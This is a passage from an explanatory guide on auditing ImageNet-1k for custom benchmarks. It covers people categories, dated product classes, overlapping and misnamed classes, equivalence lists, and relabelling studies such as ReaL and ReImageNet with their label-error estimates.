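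### People in the full database and in the 1,000 classes

The full ImageNet database once had 2,832 categories of people, whose history Luccioni and Crawford (2024) recount in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*. In 2019, Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen published a critique of these categories, many of which were insults or outdated racial terms inherited from WordNet. Others, such as "debtor" and "snob", were attached to photographs of real people even though a photograph can't show these things.

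Yang and colleagues, including members of the original ImageNet team, responded in 2020 with a plan to filter the people categories. They used crowd workers to judge whether each category was offensive and whether it was visual enough to illustrate. Only 158 people categories remained. The 2021 version of the database removed 2,674 people categories and about a million images, reducing the total from 21,841 categories to 19,167.

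Luccioni and Crawford argue that this did not solve the problem. They found that offensive images and categories remained, and they object to sorting people into fixed types by appearance at all. Whether or not a benchmark builder shares that objection, a label like "debtor" can't be tested because it has no correct answer.

The old categories are also still in use. Luccioni and Crawford looked at 65 models in a popular public library and found that 24 had used the 2011 version of the full database and only one had used the filtered version, even though 20 of the models were newer than the filtered version. A model under test may therefore have trained on categories that ImageNet has withdrawn.

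The filtering did not cover ImageNet-1k, which has three classes of people: "ballplayer, baseball player", "groom, bridegroom" and "scuba diver". It has no class for brides, children, doctors or cyclists, so a high score is not evidence that a model can recognise people in general.

People still appear in many of the photographs. A face detector, with human checks, found 562,626 faces in ImageNet-1k, and 17 per cent of the images had at least one. The labels for these images usually name something the person is wearing, holding or standing near. A multimodal language model asked what is in one of the tench photographs could fairly answer "a man holding a fish", but ImageNet has no label for the man.

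ImageNet also has a version with blurred faces. According to Hugging Face, blurring lowers accuracy by about 0.6 per cent, so a builder concerned about privacy loses little by using it. Because that figure is an average, classes that often appear near a face, such as "harmonica" or "lipstick", are worth checking separately.

### Old products and old photographs

Kisel and colleagues question whether "iPod" is a durable class, since "music player" would have lasted longer. The list also has classes for cassettes, cassette players, tape players, CD players, dial telephones, pay-phones, Polaroid cameras, typewriter keyboards and modems. It has no class for headphones, drones or tablet computers.

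Those ten dated classes account for only 1 per cent of the score, so removing them would hardly change a model's overall accuracy. The age of the photographs is a wider problem because it also affects classes whose names are still current. The organisers had collected all the pictures by 2012. "Cellular telephone", "laptop" and "television" therefore contain no later designs, and a model's score on them is little evidence of how well it recognises the versions now on sale.

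The age of the photographs matters most for tests of consumer products. For a class such as "volcano" or "violin", photographs from 2012 are as good as new ones. A builder who wants to keep the product classes could test a small set of recent photographs for each one to see whether accuracy changes with the design. If accuracy dropped sharply, the builder would still need to rule out other differences between the old and new pictures, such as the camera or the background.

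### One main object, and in one class mostly one building

Most of ImageNet's photographs also show one prominent object, partly because the team found them by searching for class names. Yin, Krishnakumar and colleagues (2026), who used a similar method for *WorldBench*, a test for multimodal language models, observed that search engines tend to return close-ups centred on a single object, especially for living things and everyday objects.

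Kisel and colleagues estimated that 15 to 21 per cent of validation images show more than one class, while the later relabelling found one in three. By either count, most images show at most one class, and a good score on such images is weak evidence that a model can find a small object on a crowded shelf.

A builder can use the boxes to check this for a particular test by dividing the area of each box by the area of its image, then reporting accuracy separately for small and large objects. If hardly any of the chosen images have a small box, the test cannot support a claim about small objects, whatever the overall score.

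In the "planetarium" class, 34 of the 50 validation images show the same building in Buenos Aires. The training images also include that building many times, but they show a much wider range of planetariums. A model that recognised only the Buenos Aires building could therefore score 68 per cent on the class, compared with a maximum of 32 per cent for a model that recognised every planetarium except that one.

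In the full validation set, 34 images account for less than 0.07 percentage points of the score, too little to matter when comparing overall results. In a benchmark of 20 kinds of building, they would account for 3.4 points. Looking at every image matters more when fewer classes are selected, and it takes only a minute or two per class with the 50 images shown as thumbnails on one sheet.

For a longer list of classes, a measure of variety can help decide which sheets to read first. Yin and colleagues use one called effective rank to compare whole benchmarks, and a builder could apply it to each class. First, an image model turns every picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar pictures get similar numbers. The next step is to subtract the average embedding and calculate how much the pictures vary in each independent direction. If λᵢ is the amount of variation in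 direction i, then:

pᵢ = λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

The result is roughly the number of directions in which the pictures differ. The effective rank is 10 if the variation is spread equally over ten directions, and close to 1 if nearly all of it is in one direction. For a class of 50 images, it cannot exceed 49.

The value depends on the choice of image model. On a related measure, one of the benchmarks that Yin and colleagues compared ranked first with SigLIP 2 and fourth with another model. The formula might also give a high value to photographs of one building taken from many angles and at different times of day, so the thumbnails are worth checking even when the value is high.

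### A class list that starts from kinds of image

Yin and colleagues built WorldBench because they thought existing lists, including WordNet's, focus on physical things and neglect much of what people now show to models. They began with seven areas: living things, objects, scenes, the digital world, academic subjects, documents and charts, and "agents", which covers robotics, games and tasks on websites.

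For most of these areas, the team asked a language model to propose subdivisions, removed or merged the redundant ones by hand, and repeated this until no major new ones appeared. The model then expanded each subdivision into specific concepts. The final list has 2,000 concepts, including "crab", "comedy show", "supply and demand curve" and "booking a flight". For most concepts, the team searched the web and picked one picture, preferring busy scenes to close-ups.

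They criticise ImageNet for giving more than 120 classes to dog breeds and none to digital images such as web pages. Both points are slightly overstated, since the official list has 118 breeds and one class called "web site". Still, ImageNet-1k has no classes for charts, diagrams or the view from a robot's camera. The seven areas are a useful checklist for test builders who want to claim that their test covers "images" in general.

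WorldBench's list also has weaknesses. The team stopped adding concepts when the language model produced no major new suggestions, which is weaker evidence of full coverage than a survey of the pictures people use. Each concept has only one image, so nobody can calculate a model's accuracy on a single concept such as crabs. The question about an image also does not have to concern the concept the team searched for, so the 2,000 concepts describe the variety of the pictures better than they describe what the questions test.

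ImageNet-1k is better for measuring accuracy on the particular physical things it includes, while a list like WorldBench's is better for finding out whether a model fails on a kind of picture nobody had thought to test.

### A worked audit: "recognises household objects"

Suppose that a builder wants to report that a model "recognises household objects" and plans to use ImageNet-1k's validation images. The first step is to decide what counts. Here the category includes furniture, appliances, utensils and small items that many homes have, and leaves out clothes, food, pets, toys and musical instruments. The next step is to go through all 1,000 names, since no single WordNet branch contains these things and nothing else. The result might look like this:

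| Part of the home | Classes that bear on the claim | Common things without a class |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen (29) | can opener, cleaver, coffee mug, coffeepot, corkscrew, Crock Pot, cup, dishwasher, Dutch oven, espresso maker, frying pan, ladle, measuring cup, microwave, mixing bowl, plate, plate rack, refrigerator, saltshaker, soup bowl, spatula, stove, strainer, teapot, toaster, tray, waffle iron, wok, wooden spoon | fork, table knife, kettle, chopping board |
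| Bathroom (12) | bath towel, bathtub, hair dryer, lotion, medicine chest, plunger, shower cap, shower curtain, soap dispenser, toilet seat, toilet tissue, washbasin | toothbrush, comb, razor, whole toilet |
| Living room and bedroom (22) | bookcase, chest, chiffonier, china cabinet, cradle, crib, desk, dining table, entertainment center, folding chair, four-poster, lampshade, pillow, quilt, rocking chair, studio couch, table lamp, television, vase, wall clock, wardrobe, window shade | ordinary bed, ordinary chair, wall mirror, book |
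| Cleaning and laundry (9) | broom, bucket, dishrag, hamper, iron, mop, vacuum cleaner, washing machine, waste bin | sponge, dustpan, ironing board |
| Desk and drawers (19) | ballpoint, candle, computer keyboard, computer mouse, envelope, hammer, laptop, lighter, mobile phone, notebook computer, padlock, pencil sharpener, printer, remote control, rubber eraser, ruler, safety pin, screwdriver, umbrella | scissors, key, pencil, light bulb, battery |

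Another person would choose a slightly different list, perhaps adding "goblet" or removing "chiffonier". The builder should therefore publish the list with its identifiers, so that others can see which classes the claim is based on.

These 91 household classes have 4,550 validation images, or 9.1 per cent of the total, so a model's overall ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to how well it does on them. If a model's accuracy fell by 20 points on these classes and stayed the same on the rest, its overall score would fall by only 1.8 points. The builder has to calculate accuracy on the 91 classes separately.

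With 4,550 images, chance variation is a fairly small concern. If accuracy were 85 per cent and the images were a random sample of such photographs, the margin of error would be about one percentage point either way. The gaps in the right-hand column are a bigger concern, because adding more pictures of waffle irons does not test whether a model recognises a fork.

The table also shows that the list tends to include specialised things rather than plain ones. It has a four-poster but no ordinary bed, and a wooden spoon but no metal one. The specialised versions might be easier for a model to recognise, because they look more distinctive, or harder, because they are rarer. ImageNet-1k cannot be used to test which is true, because it lacks the plain versions for comparison.

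After the audit, the builder could defend a claim such as "On web photographs collected by 2012, the model chose the labelled class out of 1,000 for X per cent of images from 91 classes of household object." The builder should list those classes in the report and note that they don't include forks, toothbrushes, scissors, or ordinary beds and chairs. To keep the original wording, the builder would need to add recent photographs of the missing objects, taken in the kinds of home where people will use the model.

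## Choosing, merging and naming the classes

The list of 91 household classes includes both "laptop" and "notebook computer", although most people use the two names for the same machine. If a model answers "notebook computer" for a photograph labeled "laptop", the answer is marked wrong under standard scoring. After identifying the classes relevant to a claim, a benchmark builder therefore still has to find the ones that overlap, decide how to treat them, and check that each class's name fits its photographs.

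### Why the tree does not keep classes apart

The organisers' rule that no class may be an ancestor of another relies on WordNet's tree, which does not record every overlap between classes. "African elephant" and "tusker" are both classes, so presumably neither is above the other in the tree, yet an African elephant with tusks is a tusker. A tree that gives each concept a single parent has to classify an elephant either by its family or by its tusks. A woollen cardigan also fits both "cardigan" and "wool".

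The rule also compares concepts, while a test uses photographs. WordNet defines a "sunglass" as a lens that focuses sunlight to start a fire, which is quite different from its definition of "sunglasses". But the photographs in both classes show ordinary sunglasses, probably because the search engines returned them for "sunglass" and the workers saw nothing wrong.

To find the overlaps, Kisel and colleagues worked backwards from mistakes. They started with labels that EfficientNet-L2, a strong supervised classifier, had produced for the training images. They clustered the classes with high error rates and then went through the clusters by hand. This gave them 151 classes in 48 groups, with four kinds of overlap:

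| Kind of overlap | Examples | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Special case | African elephant and tusker; bathtub and tub | One object fits both names |
| Part and whole | space bar and computer keyboard; car wheel and sports car | A picture of the whole usually includes the part |
| Near synonym | sunglass and sunglasses; laptop and notebook computer | Most people see no difference |
| Things that occur together | microphone and stage; sea anemone and anemone fish | Two separate objects share a picture |

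OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, scored 73.5 per cent on the validation images of these 151 classes and 86.6 per cent on the rest. If it had done as well on these classes as on the rest, its overall accuracy would have been two points higher. Kisel and colleagues looked for these classes among those that were hard for another model, so overlap probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

### Checking a pair of classes with counts

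A builder can test any pair of classes for overlap if people have given the images more than one label. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the validation set in this way. *Unlocking ImageNet's Multi-Object Nature* uses their labels to count how often two classes appear on the same image. For classes A and B, the share of B's images that also have label A is:

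share(A | B) = N(A and B) / N(B)

The study went through the 1,000 pairs that most often appear together, compared sample images from the likely ones, and listed about 35 ambiguous pairs. Four of them are:

| A | B | Share of B's images that also have A | Share of A's images that also have B |
|---|---|---|---|
| sunglass | sunglasses | 91% | 87% |
| laptop | notebook computer | 89% | 86% |
| monitor | screen | 87% | 39% |
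| bathtub | tub | 79% | 38% |

High shares in both directions suggest near synonyms. A high share in only one direction suggests that one class is a special case or a part of the other, but the bathtub row shows that the shares can mislead. Every bathtub is a tub, so all bathtub images should also have the label "tub". Only 38 per cent do, evidently because people did not apply the broader name consistently. The counts are useful for choosing which pairs a person should examine.

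The boxes in ReImageNet help show whether two labels on an image refer to the same object. Volkov and colleagues let annotators put several labels on one box, so two labels on the same box are two names for one object, and labels on separate boxes refer to a part or a second object.

### Laptops and notebooks: what a merger is worth

Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP on the training images of the two computer classes and recorded its answers:

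| Original label | Answer "laptop" | Answer "notebook computer" | Any other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| laptop | 35.8% | 44.6% | 19.6% |
| notebook computer | 17.2% | 65.8% | 17.0% |

OpenCLIP labelled images from the "laptop" class as "notebook" more often than as "laptop". Its mean accuracy on the two classes is (35.8 + 65.8) / 2 = 50.8 per cent if swaps between them count as errors, and (80.4 + 83.0) / 2 = 81.7 per cent if they do not.

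The effect on a whole benchmark depends on its size. Accepting the swaps adds 30.9 points on each of two classes, so with n classes of equal size the overall score rises by 2 × 30.9 / n:

- about 0.06 points with all 1,000 classes
- about 0.7 points with the 91 household classes
- about 6 points with ten classes

This assumes the model would confuse the same things in each case. With only ten names to choose from, some of its "other" answers would change. But overlaps, like the repeated planetarium, matter far more in a small benchmark than in the full set. Six points is more than the gap between many of the models people want to compare.

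### Supervised classifiers can learn which label ImageNet prefers

Overlap also affects some kinds of model more than others. Beyer and colleagues looked at "desktop computer", where 87 per cent of the images also show a monitor and 78 per cent a keyboard. They calculated that a model would match the original label about 30 per cent of the time if it recognised everything correctly and then named one of the fitting classes at random. Noisy Student, a classifier trained on ImageNet, matched it 71 per cent of the time.

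Recognising what is in the photographs isn't enough to score that high. The classifier must also have learned which of several correct labels ImageNet tends to use, perhaps from how such pictures are framed. After leaving out animals that are hard to tell apart, Beyer and colleagues found 253 classes for which a random choice among the correct labels would match ImageNet's label less than 90 per cent of the time. An image-text model given only the class names hasn't learned these labelling habits. If a benchmark compares the two kinds of model on these classes, part of the difference in their scores may come from familiarity with ImageNet's labelling.

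### "Tiger cat", where merging is not enough

Merging works for laptops because nearly everything in the two classes is the same kind of thing. "Tiger cat" is harder to merge. WordNet defines it as a cat with a striped coat, but by most dictionary definitions every such cat is a tabby, which has its own class. "Tiger cat" is also a common name for some small wild cats of Central and South America. The class contains striped pets, a few of these wild cats, and many tigers.

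OpenCLIP labelled 57.2 per cent of the "tiger cat" training images "tabby", 23.8 per cent "tiger" and only 6.9 per cent "tiger cat". Accepting "tabby" as correct would raise accuracy on the class to 64.1 per cent. The label "tiger" would still count as wrong, although it is probably right in most cases. OpenCLIP correctly classified 99.2 per cent of the images in the actual tiger class, and Kisel and colleagues use the 23.8 per cent as an estimate of the share of "tiger cat" images that show tigers. Accepting "tiger" as well would mean that a model was also marked correct when it labelled a domestic cat "tiger".

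The fault is in individual images, so no rule about class names can fix it. The builder has to relabel the images one by one or leave the class out.

### Dropping classes

Leaving out all 151 problem classes is simple, but it removes 7,550 validation images, or 15 per cent of the set. It also removes many everyday objects, such as laptops, keyboards and sunglasses, which may be what the test is for. Scores on the remaining 849 classes can't be compared with published ImageNet results.

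When two classes overlap, dropping one is often enough. A builder who drops "sunglass" and keeps "sunglasses" also has to remove "sunglass" from the possible answers. Otherwise a supervised classifier can still choose it and be marked wrong for a correct answer.

### Equivalence lists

An equivalence list keeps every image and changes only the scoring. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* gives the rule in a form that also works when an image has several labels. Let Lᵢ be the set of correct labels for image i, and E the set of equivalent pairs. The set of accepted answers is:

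Lᵢ* = Lᵢ ∪ {b : {a, b} is in E for some a in Lᵢ}

The model's answer is correct if it is in Lᵢ*. Researchers can apply this rule to saved predictions without rerunning the models, and can easily report the score with and without it.

The lists themselves do not agree. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed the remaining mistakes of two very accurate classifiers and wrote a list on which many entries run in one direction. A bathtub may be called a tub, but a tub may not be called a bathtub. The 2026 list in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* has about a dozen pairs, all of which run both ways:

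| Classes | 2022 list | 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| bathtub, tub | "tub" accepted for a bathtub | either accepted for the other |
| cassette player, tape player | "tape player" accepted for a cassette player | either accepted for the other |
| Siberian husky, Eskimo dog | "Eskimo dog" accepted for a Siberian husky | either accepted for the other |

One-way entries follow the meanings of the words, but two-way entries fit better where the photographs in both classes are much the same. For example, most of the "Eskimo dog" images show huskies. The 2022 list also accepts "Eskimo dog" for a malamute, so a multiple-choice question about a malamute may have two right answers if it includes "Eskimo dog" as a wrong one.

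Even the 2022 list sometimes relies on what the images show. It accepts "cup" as a label for a coffee mug, although the class is meant to be punch, the drink. Vasudevan and colleagues had used the validation images rather than the definitions to decide what each class includes.

Each entry on such a list removes a distinction from the test. Under the 2026 list, "library" counts as correct for a bookshop because the interiors look alike, and "lakeshore" counts for a seashore because it is hard to tell what kind of water is in the picture. That is reasonable on average, but a model gets credit for answering "library" even when a cash register is in plain view. The 2022 list treats the weasel, mink, polecat and black-footed ferret as one class, so a model isn't penalized for confusing them, and its score doesn't show whether it can tell them apart. For a test of breeds or species, it is better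 to have an expert relabel such images.

An equivalence list is also unsuitable for parts and for things that occur together. For example, a model that answers "microphone" for an empty stage is wrong. These cases need labels for each image, so that either answer counts as correct when both things are present.

### Coarser groups

A builder who doesn't need fine distinctions can pool classes into broader ones. Three well-known groupings do this for different purposes:

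- 16-class ImageNet pools classes into everyday categories such as dog, car and chair, so that people and networks can take the same test. In one experiment that Vasudevan and colleagues mention, networks made very similar mistakes to one another, but agreed with people's mistakes only slightly more than chance would predict.
- BREEDS trains a model on some members of a broad class and tests it on others. The model might learn "dog" from one set of breeds and then have to recognise breeds it has never seen.
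- tieredImageNet is for few-shot learning, in which a model has to learn new classes from a handful of examples. It sorts 608 classes into 34 groups and puts each whole group into either training, validation or testing. With a random split, a model could train on "laptop" and then meet "notebook computer" as a supposedly new class.

Pooling removes an overlap only if both classes land in the same group, and WordNet's tree is an unreliable guide to which classes belong together. A group for elephants built from the tree, for example, would probably miss "tusker". Volkov and colleagues grouped all 1,000 classes by their parents in the tree to divide up the work of relabelling, and found that the groups often made no sense. After a lot of manual revision, they had 97 groups. Half had seven classes or fewer, and the largest, birds, had 59.

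Merged categories also differ in size. A "dog" category made from 118 breeds has 5,900 validation images, while a "chair" category made from the four chair classes has 200. The builder has to decide whether to weight images or categories equally.

A scorer can assign a model's output to a group by using the most probable class or by adding up the probabilities in each group, and the two methods can give different results. Suppose a model gives a photograph a probability of 0.40 for "timber wolf", 0.30 for "Siberian husky" and 0.25 for "malamute". The most probable class is a wolf, but the group with the highest total is "dog", at 0.55. Adding up is fairer to a model that gives dogs a high total probability but splits it between breeds, but it doesn't work for models that return only words.

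### Names that mislead image-text models

Kisel and colleagues measured how much the wording of class names affects the results of OpenCLIP, which is given only a name for each class. In the first three rows below, the old name is WordNet's and the new one comes from a list that OpenAI edited for CLIP. In the last three, the old name is OpenAI's and the new one comes from Kisel and colleagues.

| Old name | Accuracy | New name | Accuracy |
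|---|---|---|---|
| sorrel | 0% | common sorrel horse | 98% |
| redbone | 0% | Redbone Coonhound | 78% |
| rock beauty, Holocanthus tricolor | 22% | rock beauty fish | 96% |
| canoe | 48% | kayak | 100% |
| vespa | 42% | motor scooter | 82% |
| coffeemaker | 48% | coffeepot | 84% |

These are among the largest gains they found, so they are a poor guide to the average class. But problems with names are common. *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models* (2022) reports that CLIP's first answer was right for 64.2 per cent of ImageNet images, and that the right answer was among its first five for 89.4 per cent. The study examined the images where the right answer was in the top five but not first, and found several faults in the class names. "Tusker" does not contain the word "elephant", so CLIP tends to choose "Asian elephant" instead. "Balloon" is too general,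 and "hot-air balloon" often works better.

Changing one name can also affect other classes, because the model chooses one name from the whole list for each image. CLIP associated "nail" with fingernails, according to *CLIP model is an Efficient Continual Learner* (2022), so OpenAI's list uses "metal nail" instead. CLIP then labelled pictures of screws "metal nail", because the name "screw" doesn't mention metal. But when Kisel and colleagues renamed "coffeemaker", accuracy on "espresso machine", whose name they left unchanged, rose from 50 to 72 per cent. The builder should therefore recalculate accuracy for every class after any change.

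Adding WordNet's synonyms does not solve the problem. *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (2024) tested models that answer in words and accepted any of these synonyms, such as "crampfish" for "electric ray", but accuracy rose by only 1 to 3 per cent.

### Whether the model or the label was at fault

The gains for "sorrel" and "canoe" look alike but have different causes. "Sorrel" is a correct name for a reddish-brown horse, but it is also the name of a plant, which many readers would think of first. OpenCLIP could already recognise the horses, so its score of 0 per cent reflected a problem with its vocabulary or the caption rather than its vision. The score of 98 per cent is not evidence that OpenCLIP knows what colour a sorrel is, because ImageNet-1k has no other class of horse and the word "horse" may be enough to identify the images.

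The label "canoe" is wrong for the validation set. All 50 validation images show kayaks, which are flatter than canoes and use a double-bladed paddle. The training images mostly show canoes, with some kayaks and other boats. Renaming the class "kayak" corrects the validation label, so a score of 100 per cent then means that the model recognises kayaks. Under either name, the validation images cannot show that a model recognises canoes. The new name makes no difference to a supervised classifier, which learned the class mainly from canoes and is tested on whether it gives kayaks the same label.

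A third explanation is that the new name suits the test images by chance. Kisel and colleagues found their names by trial and error. Anyone who tries enough names on the images used for the final score will find some that raise it by luck, and with 50 images per class, a few images classified correctly by chance noticeably raise the score.

The same risk is greater with names learned by a computer. *Learning to Name Classes for Vision and Language Models* (2023) describes a method that adjusts a class name to fit labelled images. On a set of driving scenes, it moved "tricycle" towards "rickshaw", which described the pictures better. But it also moved "traffic light" away from its usual meaning, because the few examples were portable traffic lights and some had wrong labels. Learned names are useful for finding labels that don't match their pictures, but they are a poor choice for the test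 itself. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* avoids them because a model that uses them has in effect trained on the dataset.

Renaming a class can also create an overlap. Volkov and colleagues found that the class "ear, spike, capitulum", which should show spikes of grain, consists overwhelmingly of corn. "Corn" would be an accurate name, but ImageNet-1k already has a "corn" class, so the builder would have to merge the two or drop one.

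### A procedure for choosing a subset

1. Write down the claim and list the candidate classes by identifier.
2. Look at all 50 validation images in each class and write a one-line definition of what they show. If a model will train on the subset, look at a sample of the training images too, since "canoe" is not the only class where the two could differ.
3. Search for overlaps. Twenty classes make 190 pairs, which one person can go through in an afternoon. The 91 household classes make 4,095, so it is better to start from the published groups and the counts of labels that appear together.
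4. Treat each overlap according to its kind. Merge near synonyms. For a special case, accept the broader name for the narrower thing. For parts and things that occur together, use labels for each image or drop the images that show both. Drop a class such as "tiger cat" if nobody is going to relabel it.
5. Decide how much a merged class counts. "Laptop" and "notebook computer" together have 100 images, so the builder can either keep them all, which gives computers double weight, or draw 50 at random.
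6. Choose the names from the definitions in step 2, before running any model on the test images. Check that no two classes share a name and that each name would make sense to someone who had not seen the list. If there is a need to compare wordings, use separate images and then leave the names alone.
7. Run at least one image-text model and read its most frequent confusions. A class with accuracy near zero more often has a bad name or the wrong pictures than a model that can't see it. Any correction at this stage should rest on the pictures, and should apply to every model in the comparison.
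8. Publish the identifiers, names, definitions and equivalences, with scores under both the original labels and the revised rules.

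## Checking the labels

A benchmark builder also needs to check whether each photograph belongs in its class. The competition's organisers, Russakovsky and colleagues, checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels, so 99.7 per cent were correct. A separate group had earlier reached the same figure for a sample of 80 mammal and vehicle categories from the full database. But according to ReImageNet, the 2026 relabelling by Volkov and colleagues, about 12 per cent of the validation labels are wrong.

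Chance cannot explain a difference this large. The organisers split the validation and test images at random, so both sets should have about the same share of errors. If 12 per cent of labels were wrong, a sample of 1,500 would contain about 180 errors. The two teams probably meant different things by a correct label.

### Why a yes-or-no question lets errors through

The original workers judged one class name without seeing the alternatives, so they could accept a label that was close but wrong. Beyer and colleagues show a feather boa labeled "quill" and a school bus labeled "passenger car".

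To measure this effect, *From ImageNet to Image Classification* repeated the original task on 10,000 validation images, ten from each class. It combined each image's original label with the top five guesses of ten models, which gave about 14 names per image. New workers judged each name separately. For nearly 40 per cent of images, they accepted some other name at least as often as the original label. Even when they saw only one object, they often accepted as many as ten names for it.

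Other workers then saw the most accepted names side by side and chose one for each object. They settled on far fewer names, so the yes-or-no question had caused part of the confusion. The original workers had also received some confusing material, such as overlapping Wikipedia links for "laptop" and "notebook computer".

The same question produces labels that are true but incomplete. In the study, 2,156 of the 10,000 images showed objects from more than one class. In 650 of those, most workers thought the main object was not the labelled one. A photograph labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, may mostly show the military uniform below it, which has its own class.

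If the organisers checked their 1,500 test images by viewing each one next to its label, they would have accepted many of the same errors. The 99.7 per cent figure would then mean that people rarely object to a label when they are shown no alternative.

### Earlier relabellings

Beyer and colleagues called their 2020 labels ReaL. They collected candidate names from six models. For about half of the images, all six models agreed with the original label, so the team kept it without further review. For the other 24,889, five crowd workers marked each candidate name as present, absent or uncertain. To combine their answers, the team used a statistical method that estimates how often each worker is wrong. For animals, it also counted the original label as a sixth vote, because that label drew indirectly on expert websites. ReaL has 57,553 labels on 46,837 images and none on the remaining 3,163.

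Other teams checked the labels on parts of the set. The table includes Volkov and colleagues' figures for the share of images that each team found to show more than one class.

| Relabelling | Images | Who judged them | More than one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReaL, 2020 | 50,000 | crowd workers, for about half | 14.9% |
| Shankar and colleagues, 2020 | 20,000 | three experts | 18.3% |
| *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, 2020 | 10,000 | crowd workers | 21.6% |
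| Northcutt and colleagues, 2021 | 5,440 | crowd workers | 11.0% |
| ReImageNet, 2026 | 50,000 | seven trained annotators | 33.3% |

Northcutt's team used an algorithm to pick out suspicious labels and then asked crowd workers about them. Vasudevan and colleagues give the resulting error rate as 5.83 per cent, while Kisel and colleagues give it as about 20 per cent. The workers checked only the labels the algorithm had picked out, so any errors it missed were not counted, and the lower figure is best read as a minimum.

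The share in the last column depends a good deal on how thoroughly people checked the images. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) cites another estimate by Shankar's team, which labelled 1,000 images by hand and found a share of 30 per cent, close to ReImageNet's.

Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed the 676 apparent mistakes that a very accurate classifier made on the 20,000 images from Shankar's team. In 298 cases, the five reviewers decided that the classifier's answer was right or unclear, or that the label was faulty. One answer was "taxi" for a yellow car with no taxi sign. The reviewers recognised a bridge in the background, looked up that city's taxis and found the same model of car.

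Of the 676 answers, 221 were labels that no earlier model had given, so nobody had judged them. The reviewers judged 140 of these correct. A list of valid labels built from models' guesses can therefore go out of date when a better model gives a correct label that earlier models missed.

### How Volkov and colleagues made ReImageNet

Seven people aged 16 to 50, none of them specialists in the subjects of the photographs, labelled the images. They first practised on deliberately difficult classes until their work met a set standard. One lead annotator stayed for the whole project. The annotators worked on one of the 97 class groups at a time, so they did not have to keep all 1,000 classes in mind. From time to time, the researchers secretly gave several annotators the same images and compared the results.

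Before labelling a class, an annotator looked through its photographs, wrote a working definition and proposed a new name if the old one did not fit. The team settled doubtful cases in a group chat and preferred renaming a class to rejecting its images, so the share of wrong labels would probably be higher under WordNet's definitions.

For each image, the annotator saw up to five boxes from an object detector and 20 suggested class names from OpenCLIP, with example pictures. The annotator could use, change or ignore these suggestions, mark an object as "not sure", or record that the image showed none of the 1,000 classes. The rules for overlapping classes were:

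- For a special case, annotators gave the narrower label and the software added the broader one, such as "mushroom" for an agaric.
- For a part and its whole, they labelled both.
- For near synonyms, they used either name.

At first the team set out to label every visible object. Annotators began finding things they could see only by zooming in, such as a minivan under a distant balloon. The labels then depended on how hard each person searched, so the team limited them to what a viewer notices straight away. Volkov and colleagues attribute the high share of images with several labels to this early thoroughness.

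Questions from the annotators also led to five tags for objects. "Dominant" marks the object a viewer notices first, regardless of size. The table below lists the other four and shows how much higher or lower two models score on images with each tag than on all single-label images.

| Tag | Meaning | Images | GPT-5.4 | EfficientNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crowd | five or more objects of one class in one box | 1,931 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
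| rendition | a toy, drawing or sculpture of the thing | 410 | −2.3 | −9.8 |
| text-recognition | a viewer has to read text to identify the object | 284 | +9.5 | −6.7 |
| reflection | the object appears in a mirror or in water | 228 | −2.4 | +2.5 |

EfficientNetV2, a supervised classifier, does much worse on toys and drawings. GPT-5.4, a multimodal language model, benefits from text in the picture. The differences for reflections are too small to interpret, since two percentage points on 228 images is about five images.

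The team then began a second pass with the final rules, this time using suggestions from multimodal language models. It chose these models because of an experiment in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*. Annotators looked again at images where GPT-4o had disagreed with them, without knowing which labels came from the model. In about half of the cases, they adopted its answer or added it to their own. The second pass was still under way when the team published ReImageNet, and the team expected only minor changes.

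Volkov and colleagues list several limits of their work. All the annotators are European, and some classes, such as "abaya", were unfamiliar to them. A mistake in a class's definition affects every image in the class. The suggestions, though optional, may have influenced the annotators. The work also covers only the validation set, so it gives no error rate for the training images.

### Where the 12 per cent comes from

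ReImageNet sorts the 50,000 images by how many valid labels they have and whether the original label is one of them:

| Valid labels in ReImageNet | Original label right | Original label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| one | 28,685 | 2,763 |
| several | 15,279 | 1,387 |
| none | – | 1,886 |

The wrong labels total 6,036 (2,763 + 1,387 + 1,886), or 12.1 per cent of the set. Nearly a third of them are on images that show nothing from the 1,000 classes, so no other class name could correct them. Several valid labels apply to 16,666 images, or 33.3 per cent. Only 57 per cent of the validation set fits the usual description of the task, in which a photograph has one right answer, and that answer is the original label.

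### Two relabellings find different errors

ReImageNet is one team's judgement, and ReaL provides a check on it. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the two after setting aside the 2 per cent of images with a "not sure" mark. They agree on whether the original label is right for 86 per cent of the rest:

| | Right in ReaL | Wrong in ReaL |
|---|---|---|
| Right in ReImageNet | 39,054 | 4,448 |
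| Wrong in ReImageNet | 2,402 | 3,008 |

This agreement is weaker than it sounds because most labels are right by either standard. The two would agree on about 77 per cent of images even if their rejections were unrelated. Both reject only 31 per cent of the 9,858 labels that at least one of them rejects.

Differences in method explain some of the disagreement. Guo points out that ReaL's workers accepted none of the proposed names for 6 per cent of images, whereas ReImageNet's annotators boxed any object they noticed. But ReaL would have missed any error that all six of its models repeated, because no person looked at those images.

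Kisel and colleagues found that the labels from earlier studies often differed. More than one study had reviewed 57 per cent of the validation images, but only 33 per cent of all validation images had identical labels from every study that reviewed them.

The 3,008 labels that both relabellings reject make up about 6 per cent of the images Guo compared. This cautious lower estimate of the error rate is still almost 20 times the organisers' 0.3 per cent. A benchmark builder can reasonably cite the 12 per cent figure if they add that it follows ReImageNet's definitions. Neither relabelling is reliable enough to settle a dispute over a single image without looking at the picture.

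### The weasel family

Even careful annotators can agree on a wrong answer if none of them knows the subject. Kisel and colleagues hired an expert to relabel four classes from the weasel family, with 50 validation images each:

| Class | Label right | What else the expert found |
|---|---|---|
| mink | 68% | 30% too unclear to identify |
| weasel | 44% | 16% polecats, 10% domestic ferrets, some minks, otters and badgers |
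| polecat | 32% | 40% domestic ferrets |
| black-footed ferret | 2% | 80% domestic ferrets |

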